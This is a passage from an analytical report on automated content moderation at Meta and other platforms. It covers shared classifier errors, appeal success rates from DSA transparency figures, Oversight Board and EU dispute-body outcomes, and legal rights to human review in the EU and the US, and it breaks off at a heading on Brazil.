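If three platforms share a moderation model, more people keep all their accounts than if each platform used its own model with the same error rate, but anyone the shared model wrongly flags can lose all three. The shared model is worse if losing three accounts does more than three times the harm of losing one. For most people it probably does, because someone with one account left can still reach friends and customers and explain what happened to the others.

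Combining several different models into one system may reduce mistakes. If three models each wrongly flag 2 percent of harmless posts, and their mistakes are unrelated, a system that acts only when at least two agree wrongly removes about 0.12 percent. Hedden and Raghavan find that such a combination can match or beat separate algorithms in theory, but they doubt whether it is practical. Different models do exist to combine. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) notes that many tasks have several equally accurate models that disagree about particular people.

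Testing any of this on real platforms is difficult. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) studies shared AI errors in forecasting, where events eventually show which forecasts were right. Moderation decisions have no comparable outcome to check against, and researchers would also need to know what several services did with the same post or person. The EU database doesn't show this because its entries don't identify the post or the user.

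### Correcting every copy at once

A platform can correct a shared error everywhere at once. The error may also be easier to find. Hedden and Raghavan make this point about hiring, where a single algorithm's ranking directly determines the results. In moderation, 200 unrelated mistakes look like ordinary background error, and correcting them takes 200 separate decisions. A bad entry produces a much clearer pattern, such as 210 successful appeals over the same cartoon.

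An Instagram nudity classifier removed a post from Brazil that used photographs to explain breast cancer symptoms, even though the rules allow nudity for medical purposes and the image had "Breast Cancer" written across the top in Portuguese. After the Oversight Board took up the case, Meta made its software better at recognising such context. In 30 days in early 2023, this one correction helped send to human reviewers 2,500 posts that Instagram would previously have removed.

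A full correction has to undo past damage as well as protect future posts. For a bad entry in a hash bank, the platform needs to remove the entry, stop anyone from adding it again, restore every copy removed because of it, cancel the resulting strikes and reopen any accounts closed because of those strikes. If the platform has shared the hash with other companies, they need to do the same.

Meta has built some safeguards against repeated errors. Its reply to the Oversight Board, *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, last updated in June 2023, describes alerts for sudden increases in appeals across most of the company's image banks. Staff review the flagged images and move harmless ones to "ignore" banks, which protect later copies from removal. Some teams remove images with high appeal rates from the banks within 48 hours. Meta also expected more teams to adopt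 an "appeals circuit breaker", which pauses enforcement against an image after a small number of successful appeals.

A circuit breaker that halts automated removals after enough successful appeals could greatly limit the damage. Suppose 2 percent of people appeal, 98 percent of them win, and the breaker trips after five successful appeals. It would trip after about 255 removals, so if people posted the 10,000 copies gradually and reviewers answered appeals at once, nearly all the copies would stay up. But a harmless image with only 100 copies would draw about two appeals and never trip the breaker. And if the bank scanned old posts, it might delete all 10,000 copies before anyone had answered the first appeal.

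The ignore banks carry the opposite risk. If someone adds a violating image to one by mistake, every copy of that image may stay up.

Meta's *Symbols Adopted By Dangerous Organizations* (2025) says that by August 2025 the company had a system, covering all its image banks for dangerous organisations, that detected when banked images increasingly matched harmless content. The Board wanted something similar for the symbols on Meta's list, such as the kolovrat, a type of swastika that both neo-Nazis and some pagans use. A badly chosen symbol can cause wrongful removals of many different pictures, so checking individual images may miss the pattern. In its update for the second half of 2025, Meta was still relying on the existing system and assessing whether to do more.

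Meta has explained how it fixes the bank entry and protects later uploads, but it has been much less clear about whether it restores the copies it has already deleted and cancels the strikes. It did both for the Colombian cartoon, and Facebook restored 533,000 posts without appeals in spring 2020, so mass restoration is possible. Outsiders can't tell whether it happens routinely when no Oversight Board case is pending. The Board asked Meta to publish the error rates of its banks, but Meta refused, saying that figures for one part of a larger system could confuse people. Meta could address that concern by publishing an explanation with the figures, so it is a poor reason to withhold them.

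YouTube can disable a faulty Content ID reference file, but a classifier or language model has no single bad entry to delete. Engineers have to retrain it, change its threshold or rewrite its instructions, then run the new version on old removals to find posts it would now leave up. Chance and Chang's experiment with reclaimed slurs showed that an exception meant to protect harmless posts can also make a model more lenient toward abuse. Because a change applies to every post at once, engineers need to test it on violations as well as on the posts it is meant to protect.

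## How far can an appeal undo a wrongful decision?

Correcting a database entry or a classifier can help everyone affected by a mistake, but only if the platform notices a pattern. Most mistakes are too scattered for a platform to notice one, so the person who lost the post or account has to appeal.

Let a be the share of wrongful decisions that users are able to appeal, b the share of those that they do appeal, and c the share of those appeals that succeed. The share of wrongful decisions that appeals repair is then

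a × b × c.

In an invented example, a platform makes 1,000 wrongful decisions. Users can appeal 900 of them (a = 0.9), do appeal 90 of those (b = 0.1) and win 54 of the appeals (c = 0.6). Appeals correct 5.4 percent of the mistakes, although most appeals succeed. Of the other 946 mistakes, 810 stand because users didn't appeal, 100 because they couldn't, and 36 because the reviewer upheld them.

| Factor | Value in the example | Share repaired if it rises by 10 points | Share repaired if it rises to 100% |
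|---|---|---|---|
| Open to appeal (a) | 90% | 6.0% | 6% |
| Appealed (b) | 10% | 10.8% | 54% |
| Reversed (c) | 60% | 6.3% | 9% |

The appeal rate matters most because it is the lowest of the three rates and has the most room to rise. Even if reviewers made no errors, 91 percent of the mistakes would remain. Software that made 6 percent fewer mistakes would spare 60 people, more than the appeals system helps, and none of them would have to wait.

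A successful appeal recovers less the longer it takes. If v is the share of the original value that is left when the platform restores the post or account, users recover a × b × c × v of what they lost. The next table assumes that a post loses half its remaining audience every six hours and that an account loses half its remaining value every 60 days. Both rates are guesses. The first delay in the table is Meta's median time for deciding an appeal in the EU, and the last is the average time at the EU's best-documented independent dispute body.

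| Time until restoration | Value left in the post | Value left in the account |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 hours | 90% | nearly 100% |
| 1 day | 6% | 99% |
| 65 days | practically none | 47% |

The delay starts when the penalty is imposed, before the user appeals. A user who sees the notice after eight hours and wins an appeal 54 minutes later gets the post back with 36 percent of its audience left to reach.

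### What Facebook's figures show

Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) has enough detail to estimate some of these factors. The table covers the EU from January to June 2025. The percentages are approximate because some complaints and restorations concern decisions made before January.

| Penalty | Decisions | Appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Reversed on appeal, as a share of decisions |
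|---|---|---|---|---|
| All post removals | 23.8 million | 9.5% | 35% | 3.3% |
| Nudity and sexual activity | 2.9 million | 14% | 55% | 7.6% |
| Spam | 10.9 million | 3.6% | 27% | 1.0% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1.4 million | 23% | 17% | 4.0% |
| Hateful conduct | 0.9 million | 21% | 12% | 2.5% |
| All account closures | 108.7 million | 3.5% | 23% | 0.8% |
| Closures for account integrity | 106.3 million | 2.7% | 20% | 0.5% |
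| Closures for fraud | 0.3 million | 37% | 36% | 13% |
| Closures under all other rules | 2.1 million | 40% | 31% | 12% |

These rates can't go straight into the model, because Facebook's figures cover all decisions and the model covers only wrongful ones. A spammer who loses a fake account usually has no reason to appeal and can just open another, so wronged users probably appeal much more often than the average.

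The number of restored posts gives a better estimate. Facebook restored 786,000 posts after appeals. If one in ten removals was wrong, as Meta's worldwide audit found for the third quarter of 2025, there were about 2.4 million wrongful removals and appeals reversed about a third of them. If only 4 percent were wrong, as Meta reported to the EU for automated removals later that year, appeals reversed 83 percent. That seems implausibly high, since at least five in six wronged users would have had to appeal. More likely, the error rate was above 4 percent or many of the restorations didn't correct mistakes.

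The 5.4 percent in the example is clearly too low for Facebook posts, because it would mean that about 61 percent of the removals were wrong.

Reversal rates for account closures differ even more by category. Nearly 98 percent of closures were for account integrity, a category that presumably consists mostly of fake accounts. Among the 2.1 million closures under rules other than account integrity and fraud, users appealed 40 percent and Facebook reversed about one in eight. Someone who loses an account over something they supposedly posted therefore belongs to a group whose reversal rate is far higher than the overall 0.8 percent. Facebook restored 861,537 closed accounts after appeals in those six months, or nearly 4,800 a day.

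Appeals also succeeded often in some categories where software made most of the removals. They succeeded 55 percent of the time for nudity, where 94 percent of removals were automated, and 17 percent of the time for bullying, where 15 percent were. A person can often see that a classifier has mistaken a painting for pornography, but a second reviewer may read an insult the same way the first did. Reviewers may also hesitate to overrule each other. Spam fits the pattern less well, since almost all of its removals were automated but its appeals were only moderately successful.

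The model leaves out users who get their posts back without appealing. Meta reports an "automation overturn rate", the share of automated decisions it later reversed for any reason. The rate was 4.1 percent for Facebook and Instagram together. For ordinary Facebook posts, it ranged from 5.9 percent in Slovenian to 24.7 percent in Maltese, and was 10.7 percent in English and 23.1 percent in Italian. The combined rate is lower than the rate for any language, perhaps because it also includes accounts. A high rate in one language could mean that the software made more mistakes in it or that Meta found a larger share of them. A single mass restoration could also raise the rate a lot.

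Success rates differ widely between platforms. In figures published by March 2025, 15 percent of YouTube appeals succeeded, compared with 35 percent of appeals over Facebook posts. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) gives an average of 30 percent across all platforms. It doesn't give the number of decisions that users could have appealed, so the average can't show how many wronged users never appealed.

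### Where appeals break down

Some users never get to appeal. Instagram recorded no appeals for a quarter in 2020, and several people who commented on the Oversight Board's account case said they had found no way to contest a ban. When a platform closes an account, the owner can also lose access to the reasons for the closure and the appeal button. The Oversight Board therefore wants people to keep access to both after a permanent ban, and to be able to download a record of their past violations.

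Others can appeal but don't know what to argue against. In a public comment to the Oversight Board, Levi Beers, a Facebook user in the United States, wrote that Meta permanently disabled his account in January 2026, refused his request for a review and told him he couldn't make another. His only guess at the reason was that he had once run a Facebook group advocating for the herbal drug kratom, but the group had been defunct since about 2018. Meta also gave him no case number, so he had no way to point a support agent or an outside body to the decision. This is only his side of the story, but a reference number would be easy to provide and would help even if the ban was correct.

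A user who does know the reason for a decision may be unable to respond to it in an appeal. The parent who photographed a rash for a doctor needs to explain that purpose, because it isn't visible in the picture. Slaughter and May's *TikTok and Meta found to have breached DSA* reports that the European Commission, in a preliminary finding, objected that Meta's appeals don't let users add explanations or supporting evidence. Meta denies breaking the law and says it has changed its appeal tools since the rules took effect.

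An appeal can also fail because the same software judges the case again. If a model always gives the same answer to the same input, an appeal that adds no information will never succeed. If a second model hears the appeals and repeats 70 percent of the first one's mistakes, it will correct 30 percent of the mistakes that users appeal. Review by a different model or a person, or new evidence from the user, can raise the share of mistakes corrected.

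Thirty-five percent of appeals over Facebook posts succeeded, so Facebook can't have handled every appeal by rerunning the same test. Something must have changed the second time, such as the reviewer, the threshold or the information. But Facebook may still have pointlessly repeated the same test for some kinds of violation, and the published figures don't separate appeals that software decided from those that people decided.

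Being able to appeal doesn't necessarily make people feel better treated. *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) reports an online experiment that tested several appeal designs. Compared with having no appeal, none of the designs made participants see the automated decision as fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or feel more in control. In their written appeals, participants disputed the decision itself, but some also objected to the use of automation, the system's inconsistency or content moderation in general. An individual appeal can't settle these broader objections. The experiment measured how people felt about the process, so it isn't evidence that appeals fail to correct mistakes.

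### Meta's promise of human review

On March 19, 2026, Meta wrote in a news announcement that people would "continue to play a key role" in decisions such as appeals of account disablement. On its transparency site the same day, Meta said that expert teams make "the final decision" on those appeals. The first wording could describe a system in which software refuses most appeals while people write the instructions and check samples. The second seems to rule that out, unless it covers only the appeals that get past an automated first stage.

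Many users told the Oversight Board that Meta had denied their appeals "within moments of submission", or that they believed no person had looked at their appeal. Some had opened a new account just to pay for Meta Verified, a subscription that includes round-the-clock support from an agent, and still got no useful help.

In its statement, Meta listed human decisions on these appeals under the heading "What's the Same", which presents them as existing practice. The comments are weak evidence about that practice. They can't show that Meta broke a promise, because the Board stopped taking comments on February 3, six weeks before the statement. A fast refusal doesn't prove that software made the decision, since a reviewer with a short queue could look at one picture and decide within a minute. Meta's median of 0.9 hours, which includes appeals over single posts, is also consistent with either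 explanation.

Meta could afford to have a person review every appeal over a closed Facebook account, at least in the EU. Facebook received 3.8 million of these appeals there in the first half of 2025, or about 21,000 a day. If each took five minutes (a guess), reviewing them would take 1,750 hours a day. That is about 230 people working seven and a half hours each, a small part of Meta's 40,000 safety and security staff. Worldwide appeals would need many more reviewers, and difficult cases take longer than five minutes, but the cost wouldn't be excessive given that closing an account is the company's heaviest penalty.

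Human reviewers can make mistakes too, as the case of Ryan, the former teacher from London, showed. Meta could settle much of the dispute about automation by publishing the share of account appeals that a person decided and the success rate for each kind of review.

#### The AI support assistant

Meta has automated much of its customer support. In *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025), Meta announced a central support hub and said that the relative success rate for recovering hacked accounts had risen by more than 30 percent in the United States and Canada that year. A 30 percent relative increase could mean a rise from 50 to 65 percent or from 10 to 13 percent. ETCentric's *Meta Combines Facebook, Instagram Support into Single Hub* quotes Meta as saying that AI was helping it avoid closing accounts by mistake and that appeals now had fewer steps.

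In March 2026 Meta began rolling out an AI support assistant worldwide. It typically replies in under five seconds and can reset a password or report an impersonator. For moderation decisions, Meta lists three functions: explaining a decision, describing the options for appeal and tracking an appeal's progress. The assistant could raise the share of people who appeal, the change that would help most in the model's example, but it doesn't improve the second judgement.

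The people who most need Meta's assistant may not be able to reach it, because it is part of the Facebook and Instagram apps. By March, Meta had started offering it to people who couldn't log in, but only in some cases in the United States and Canada. The Oversight Board thinks that assistants could explain the rules well at the right moment if their answers match the written policies. Meta would need to make those policies consistent, since two of its pages give different rules for when a user gets a 30-day restriction.

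### The Oversight Board's first account case

On June 4, 2026, the Oversight Board published its first decision about a permanent ban, and it sided with Meta. The case concerned the Instagram user who had posted a journalist's face with a bullseye over it. Meta itself had referred the case, along with three of the user's other posts. One was a sexual insult against the same journalist, one used an anti-gay slur against politicians, and one showed a couple apparently having oral sex on public transport and called for their deportation.

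The Board found that Meta was right to remove all five posts and close the account. It judged the threats credible, saw no public interest in them and noted that repeated warnings and penalties hadn't changed the user's behaviour. It concluded that a permanent ban was the least intrusive way to keep the journalist safe.

Meta's staff had made this decision after an escalated review, so the case didn't test an automated ban. Most of the more than 750 public comments were about other people's bans, which the Board couldn't rule on. Its charter doesn't allow it to hear appeals from people who have lost their accounts, and it took this case only as a pilot, at Meta's request.

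The Board criticised how Meta handles bans in general. Meta had taken too long to review the threats, which left the journalist in danger. The delay also gave the user fewer chances to change course, because Meta found several of his violations at once in the final review. Staff who decide whether a single violation justifies a ban have to weigh factors as vague as "user behavior and recent activity", so two reviewers could reach different results on the same facts. They also have no intermediate penalty for serious threats. The Board suggested that a long temporary suspension could sometimes be enough.

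The decision then sets out principles for Meta and the rest of the industry. The Board wants platforms to publish the number of strikes that leads to a ban, to tell users whether automation played a part in a penalty, and to report bans by rule, region and language, with separate totals for bans over a single violation. The Board doesn't discuss the risk that a persistent abuser could use a published strike threshold to stop one strike short of a ban.

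The Board says that running "the same decision through the same automated process" on appeal and expecting a different result is not effective. Users should be able to give written reasons while they can still see the company's justification and any exceptions to the rule. The Board also suggests labels that a user could attach to an appeal, such as news reporting or satire. Many people would find choosing a label easier than writing an argument, and the reviewer would know which exception to check. Spammers would use the labels too, so a platform couldn't accept them without checking.

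The Board accepts that AI can make reviews more accurate and asks platforms to prioritise human review for "edge cases", especially when a single violation can close an account. It doesn't ask for a person to decide every appeal, so its request is weaker than Meta's own statement that people make the final decision. The request also depends on software recognising doubtful cases, which is difficult for a language model whose scores cluster near 0 and 1.

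Meta has to respond to the Board's formal recommendations within 60 days, but the Board issued none because the case was a pilot. It expects to issue them in later account cases. In March, before the decision, Turner (2026) wrote for Meta in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* that the review would bring "greater transparency" to decisions affecting people's presence on its platforms.

### Independent dispute bodies in the EU

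People in the EU can also take a dispute to one of nine independent bodies certified under the Digital Services Act. These bodies are free or nearly free for users. Platforms have to deal with them in good faith but don't have to follow their decisions.

Appeals Centre Europe is the best documented of these bodies and covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), it received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, about 12,400 of them eligible. Its staff ask the platform for the disputed content and judge whether the decision followed the platform's rules. If the platform sends nothing within 30 days, the centre can make a default decision in the user's favour.

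Of its 10,285 decisions that year, 7,378 were default decisions. It reviewed the content in the other 2,907 and overturned the platform in 59 percent of them. That figure is a poor guide to wrongful removals because most of the reviewed cases were complaints that a platform had left harmful content up.

| Type of dispute | Eligible disputes | Decided after reviewing the content | Platform overturned |
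|---|---|---|---|
| Suspended account | over 5,000 | fewer than 150 | 35% |
| Removed content | about 2,000 | nearly 600 | 52% |
| Content left up | nearly 5,000 | over 2,100 | 63% |

More than 5,000 people had eligible disputes over a suspended account, but at most about 50 got an evidence-based ruling that the platform was wrong. Meta sent the relevant content in fewer than 100 of the more than 4,600 disputes over Facebook and Instagram suspensions. A default decision, made without that content, gives the user a formal win, but nobody outside the platform has examined the ban, and the platform has little reason to respect the result.

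Courthouse News reports that platforms often blame "operational limitations". According to the centre, some say they can't find the content, and some send only the text of the user's profile. In *The DSA’s Sleeping Giant is Waking Up*, Hughes (2026), who runs the centre, explains that it asks for the last item from the account that led to a moderation decision. In many of these cases there may be no such item, because most of the suspended users had supposedly broken rules about accounts, which platforms sometimes enforce on the basis of logins, links to other accounts or patterns of activity. The centre would then need the evidence the platform used instead, which the platform may be even less willing to share.

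YouTube sent the centre nothing at first. It said the centre lacked the necessary privacy safeguards, as reported in *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes*. The two have since agreed on how to share data, and YouTube has sent its first cases.

Many of the people with the most to lose can't use the centre. It doesn't accept disputes about child sexual abuse material or hacked accounts, which probably excludes most of the users whom Meta accused of child sexual exploitation. The Hungarian dispute body has also rejected cases in which a platform suspended an account after it was hacked.

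#### Do the platforms comply?

*State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, compares the first reports from five dispute bodies. Eder and Russo work for one of them, User Rights in Berlin, and their co-authors work for a company that sells moderation software and advice, so they have an interest in the system's success. User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4 percent of concluded proceedings. But in disputes over restricted content that it expected the platform to supply, it made 66 percent of its decisions without the information it needed, and nearly all of those favored the user. In cases with a substantive legal review, it found the platform's decision unjustified 72.1 percent of the time, which is a fairer measure of how often platforms were wrong in the disputes people brought.

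User Rights also found that the outcome matched its recommendation in almost 90 percent of cases at TikTok and about 13 percent at Meta. Complainants got what they wanted 69 percent of the time at TikTok, 53 percent at LinkedIn and less than 7 percent at Meta.

Appeals Centre Europe's earlier figures looked better for Meta. RTÉ reported that by the end of August 2025, Meta had implemented around half, or about 100, of the decisions against it that it had answered. TikTok had answered in 20 cases and complied in half. The two sets of figures for Meta may not conflict, since a company that answers selectively can comply with half of the decisions it answers but a much smaller share of the total. The centre says it still doesn't get consistent information on compliance.

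At the start of a dispute, User Rights sends the complainant's explanation to the platform and invites it to reconsider. Platforms reversed their decisions at this stage, before any ruling, in 35.8 percent of completed cases. The rate ranged from around 2 percent at one platform to more than half at another. This fits the idea that many appeals fail because nobody has read the user's reasons. However, platforms may also reverse their decisions because they pay the costs of these proceedings, or because a person is looking at the case for the first time.

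Outside review reaches very few people. Facebook refused about 2.9 million EU appeals over closed accounts in the first half of 2025. Appeals Centre Europe received about 14,000 requests to review suspensions across all the platforms it covers between June 2025 and March 2026. Many of the refused appeals must have come from spammers and scammers, but the gap is too large for that to explain it fully, and the centre complains that platforms do little to tell users it exists.

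The dispute bodies may still affect cases they never see. Agarwal and colleagues point out that their rulings offer outside evidence of mistakes that a platform refused to admit. In the first half of 2025, the bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52 percent of the closed cases from more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. People thought these disputes were worth pursuing, so the rate doesn't apply to refused appeals in general. It does suggest that a platform would find plenty of mistakes by rechecking a random sample of refused appeals.

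### What a reversal cannot restore

A post about a rally or a storm is most useful in the first hours. In December 2025, a Czech photographer asked Appeals Centre Europe to review Facebook's removal of an artistic nude. The photographer had blurred the nipples, as the rules require, and Meta restored the image in March 2026. An art photograph probably loses little in three months, but the same delay would make a campaign video useless. Even the 90-minute suspension of No Kings covered the height of the protests, and lifting it could not get the missing posts to people who had already gone home.

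An appeal usually doesn't recover lost income either. A shop that earns $100 a day through its page would lose $6,500 in the 65 days that Appeals Centre Europe takes on average, and getting the page back wouldn't repay any of it. Platforms can sometimes protect the money at stake, as YouTube does by holding ad revenue while a copyright dispute is open. A platform can't do the same for sales lost to another shop, but it could at least stop charging for ads that lead to a disabled page.

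Deleted data is the most avoidable loss. Several people told the Oversight Board that they couldn't download their content after a ban, and Beers lost years of messages with his wife. If a platform deletes an account's contents before the owner has exhausted every appeal, an owner who later wins gets back an empty account. Keeping the data until then would cost little. The platform could also let the owner download private messages and photographs during the ban, unless the law forbids it or the files are the suspected violation.

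Restoring an account doesn't repair its owner's reputation. Friends and customers who saw the page disappear may never hear that the platform made a mistake, and an unexplained restoration gives the owner nothing to show them. A written statement that the accusation was false would help owners, particularly teachers and others who work with children.

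## Does the law give people a right to a human decision?

In the European Union, a platform may use software to close an account automatically, but if the owner complains, the platform may not rely on software alone to decide the complaint. Few other laws require this much, and only one clearly requires a person to decide before the account is closed.

| Law | Must a person decide before the penalty? | Must a person take part if the user objects? |
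|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | No | Yes |
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | Sometimes | Yes, if the decision is serious enough |
| EU Platform Work Directive | Yes, for workers' accounts | Yes |
| US federal law | No | No |
| Brazilian data protection law | No | No, though the company must review the decision |

### What the Digital Services Act requires

The DSA does not require a person to look at a post or account before the platform acts. It defines content moderation as activities "whether automated or not" (Council of the European Union, 2022). Even when someone reports illegal content, the platform may handle the report automatically if it tells that person so. According to *Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024), the complaint stage is where the law requires human involvement.

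Article 17 requires the platform to give the user "a clear and specific statement of reasons" by the day a penalty starts. The statement must include the facts the platform relied on, the rule, why the content broke it and how to contest the decision. It must also disclose any use of automation in finding the content or choosing the penalty. Platforms don't have to send a statement to spammers or to users whose contact details they don't have.

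A notice that only names a rule falls well short of this, and some notices contain even less. Fran Soza Martínez, a Nicaraguan journalist in Berlin, lost two Instagram accounts in May 2026 because Meta had closed the Facebook account linked to them. According to *Metas Willkür unterworfen* (Ströbele Romero, 2026), Meta's email gave him no specific reason. When he followed the link to contest the decision, he saw a message saying that Meta was reviewing his documents, although he hadn't submitted any. Meta says its explanations comply with the DSA.

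Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets users complain free of charge for at least six months after a decision, and the platform must reverse the decision "without undue delay" if the complaint shows it was unjustified. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and platforms may not make them "solely on the basis of automated means". The article requires a "timely" answer but sets no deadline, and it exempts most small companies.

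Both articles may have a gap. They apply when a platform acts because "information provided by the recipient" is illegal or breaks its terms. If a platform closes an account because of its login pattern or its links to other accounts, the company could argue that the closure was not based on information the user provided. But Article 20 also requires platforms to consider whether the user's "conduct" justified the penalty, which favours a broader reading. The question matters because nearly all of Facebook's account closures in the EU are for account integrity.

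The DSA doesn't set a maximum error rate either. A platform that truthfully reported that 40 percent of its removals were wrong would meet its reporting duties under Articles 15 and 42. A regulator could still object under Article 14, which requires platforms to enforce their rules in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner", but it would have no numerical limit in the law to cite.

### The Commission's case against Meta

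The European Commission opened formal proceedings against Meta on April 30, 2024, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram didn't let users "effectively challenge content moderation decisions", as it wrote in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025). It objected in part that users couldn't explain themselves or submit evidence.

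Meta then offered changes, and the Commission made them legally binding on November 30, 2026. Meta has four months to carry them out, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. People who appeal will get a text box and can attach up to three files, according to The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026). The parent who photographed a rash could then send a doctor's letter, which no classifier would have had.

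The changes don't settle who will read that letter. Martha Dimitratou, who runs Repro Uncensored, wants Meta to explain who will examine the evidence and how much of that work it will automate. She also wants deadlines for lifting wrongful bans. Her group has documented more than 700 reports from Europe this year, over 360 of them from EU countries, according to *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* (Ströbele Romero, 2026). In October, Meta didn't answer when Ströbele Romero asked whether it guaranteed human oversight of appeals, which Article 20 already requires.

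Meta avoided a fine by making these commitments. The Commission told Ströbele Romero that ending this part of the case doesn't mean it found Meta compliant, and that it could open new proceedings. But it has none open on Meta's content moderation or complaint channels, so it isn't formally investigating whether people really take part in Meta's appeal decisions.

Three days later, the Commission put opposing pressure on Meta with a preliminary finding that it had done too little against scam ads, partly because it had failed to detect fake accounts that post them in bulk, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). A final decision could bring a fine of up to 6 percent of Meta's worldwide turnover. Meta could most easily respond by closing suspicious accounts on weaker evidence, but this would also close more innocent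 people's accounts. The Commission also asked for better training and resources for human reviewers, so it isn't asking only for more automation.

Users can complain to national regulators without waiting for the Commission, and qualified organisations can sue on behalf of a group. The Digital Freedom Fund's *Legal Pathways for Platform Accountability in Europe* notes that most DSA complaints were still pending when it was written, though some companies had complied as soon as someone filed one.

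### When data protection law forbids an automated ban

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, goes further than the DSA for some decisions. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or "similarly significantly affects" them. The EU's Court of Justice treats this as a prohibition, so it applies even if people don't object in advance.

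Closing an account through which someone earns a living probably affects them significantly enough for the right to apply, while deleting one comment probably doesn't. In cases between these, courts have to look at how the person used the account. Only individuals have the right, so a company or campaign group that loses its page may have no claim under the GDPR.

The best-known social media case concerned a milder penalty than a ban. In October 2023, X made the account of Danny Mekić, a Dutch technology researcher, harder to find after he shared a post about an EU proposal on child abuse material. He sued, and in July 2024 the Amsterdam District Court ruled that X's decision was automated and that it affected him significantly, partly because he used the account for work. In a separate judgment that week, the court found that X had broken its contract with him and its DSA duty to give reasons.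 It awarded him €1.87, a share of his subscription fee.

If reduced visibility counts as a significant effect, permanently closing an account like Mekić's surely does too. But a Dutch district court can't bind courts elsewhere, and the ruling is less helpful to someone who used an account only to talk to friends. Few people would sue for the €1.87 Mekić received in compensation, so the case is useful mainly as a precedent for others.

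Article 22 has exceptions that let a company automate a significant decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person still has the right to "human intervention" and to contest the decision.

A platform would probably rely on the contract exception and argue that it can't run a service of its size without automated moderation. That argument is strong when applied to spam accounts, which software closes by the million, but much weaker for a ten-year-old account with thousands of real messages, because such closures are rare enough for somebody to check. Even if a court accepted the argument, the user could still demand that a person review the decision afterwards, much as under Article 20 of the DSA.

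### Workers get a stronger right

Under the European Union's Platform Work Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024), a decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account "shall be taken by a human being". The worker can then ask for a written explanation and a review, and the platform has two weeks to reply. The directive covers people who find work through apps, of whom there are about 43 million in the EU, according to Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*.

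The reason for treating workers differently is that an app can end their income overnight. Human Rights Watch, where both Simet and Bacciarelli work, surveyed platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those said the company later cleared them. The results are self-reported, but they suggest that a check beforehand would have prevented many of the suspensions.

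The directive covers platforms that organise paid work, such as ride-hailing and delivery apps. It doesn't cover platforms that mainly let people resell goods, and it is unlikely to cover a musician who finds bookings through Instagram. That distinction is hard to defend to the person who loses the income. Talon Doak, the DJ from Calgary, lost work when Meta closed his account, as a courier does when a delivery app closes theirs. An EU musician in his position would have to rely on the GDPR.

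Most workers can't use the new right yet. A directive normally takes effect through national laws, and workers generally can't enforce one directly against a private company. Only four of the 27 member states met the deadline of December 2, 2026, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026). Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had passed their laws by December 1. The fourth was apparently Lithuania, based on *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). Eight states, including Germany and Denmark, hadn't published a draft, according to Simet and Bacciarelli.

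In August 2026, the Netherlands fined Uber €825 million for using automated systems to dismiss drivers. The fine presumably rests on the GDPR rather than the directive, since the directive's deadline was still more than three months away.

### Why most Americans have no claim

A banned user in the United States faces obstacles in contract law, federal statute and the Constitution, usually starting with the contract. Platforms typically reserve the right to close accounts at their discretion, and Meta's terms have long limited what a user can recover to the greater of $100 or the amount the user paid in the past year.

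The second is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which prevents courts from treating a platform as the "publisher or speaker" of what other people post. It protects platforms when they leave harmful posts up, and courts have also applied it to removals and bans, on the grounds that deciding what not to publish is part of a publisher's job. In 2021 a California appeals court used it to reject a suit by Meghan Murphy, a writer whom Twitter had permanently banned.

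In narrow circumstances, a user can get around Section 230 by suing a company for breaking a specific promise. In *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009), a federal appeals court let a woman pursue a claim because a Yahoo employee had allegedly promised her personally to remove fake profiles of her. A banned user might point to Meta's statement on its transparency site in March 2026 that expert teams make the final decision when users appeal disabled accounts. In a news announcement the same day, Meta said only that people would play a key role in such decisions. A court could easily find both statements too general, since Meta addressed them to everyone and didn't put them in the user's contract.

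The First Amendment limits the government, so it gives users no right to stay on a private platform. In 2021, Florida and Texas passed laws restricting how large platforms could moderate. The Texas law also required platforms to explain removals and to decide appeals within 14 business days, but it didn't require a person to decide them. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent challenges to both laws back to the lower courts because those courts hadn't considered everything the laws covered. But the majority wrote that choosing which posts to include in a feed is expression protected by the First Amendment.

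The ruling didn't settle whether a state could require explanations or human appeals. The majority said courts should ask whether a duty to explain decisions unduly burdens the platform's expression, and a modest requirement might pass that test. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett considered a company that tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and leaves the tool to work out what that means. She asked whether any person has then made an expressive choice that the First Amendment protects, but she didn't answer. If courts eventually decide that no one has, platforms that automate their decisions could have less constitutional protection than platforms that employ people to make them.

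A few people have received settlements without winning in court. Donald Trump sued Facebook, Twitter and YouTube over his suspensions in 2021, and a judge dismissed the Twitter case the next year. After he returned to power, all three companies settled, with Facebook's owner, Meta, paying $25 million. The settlements set no legal precedent, and few banned users have as much influence over the companies they sue.

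### Brazil removed the human from its law

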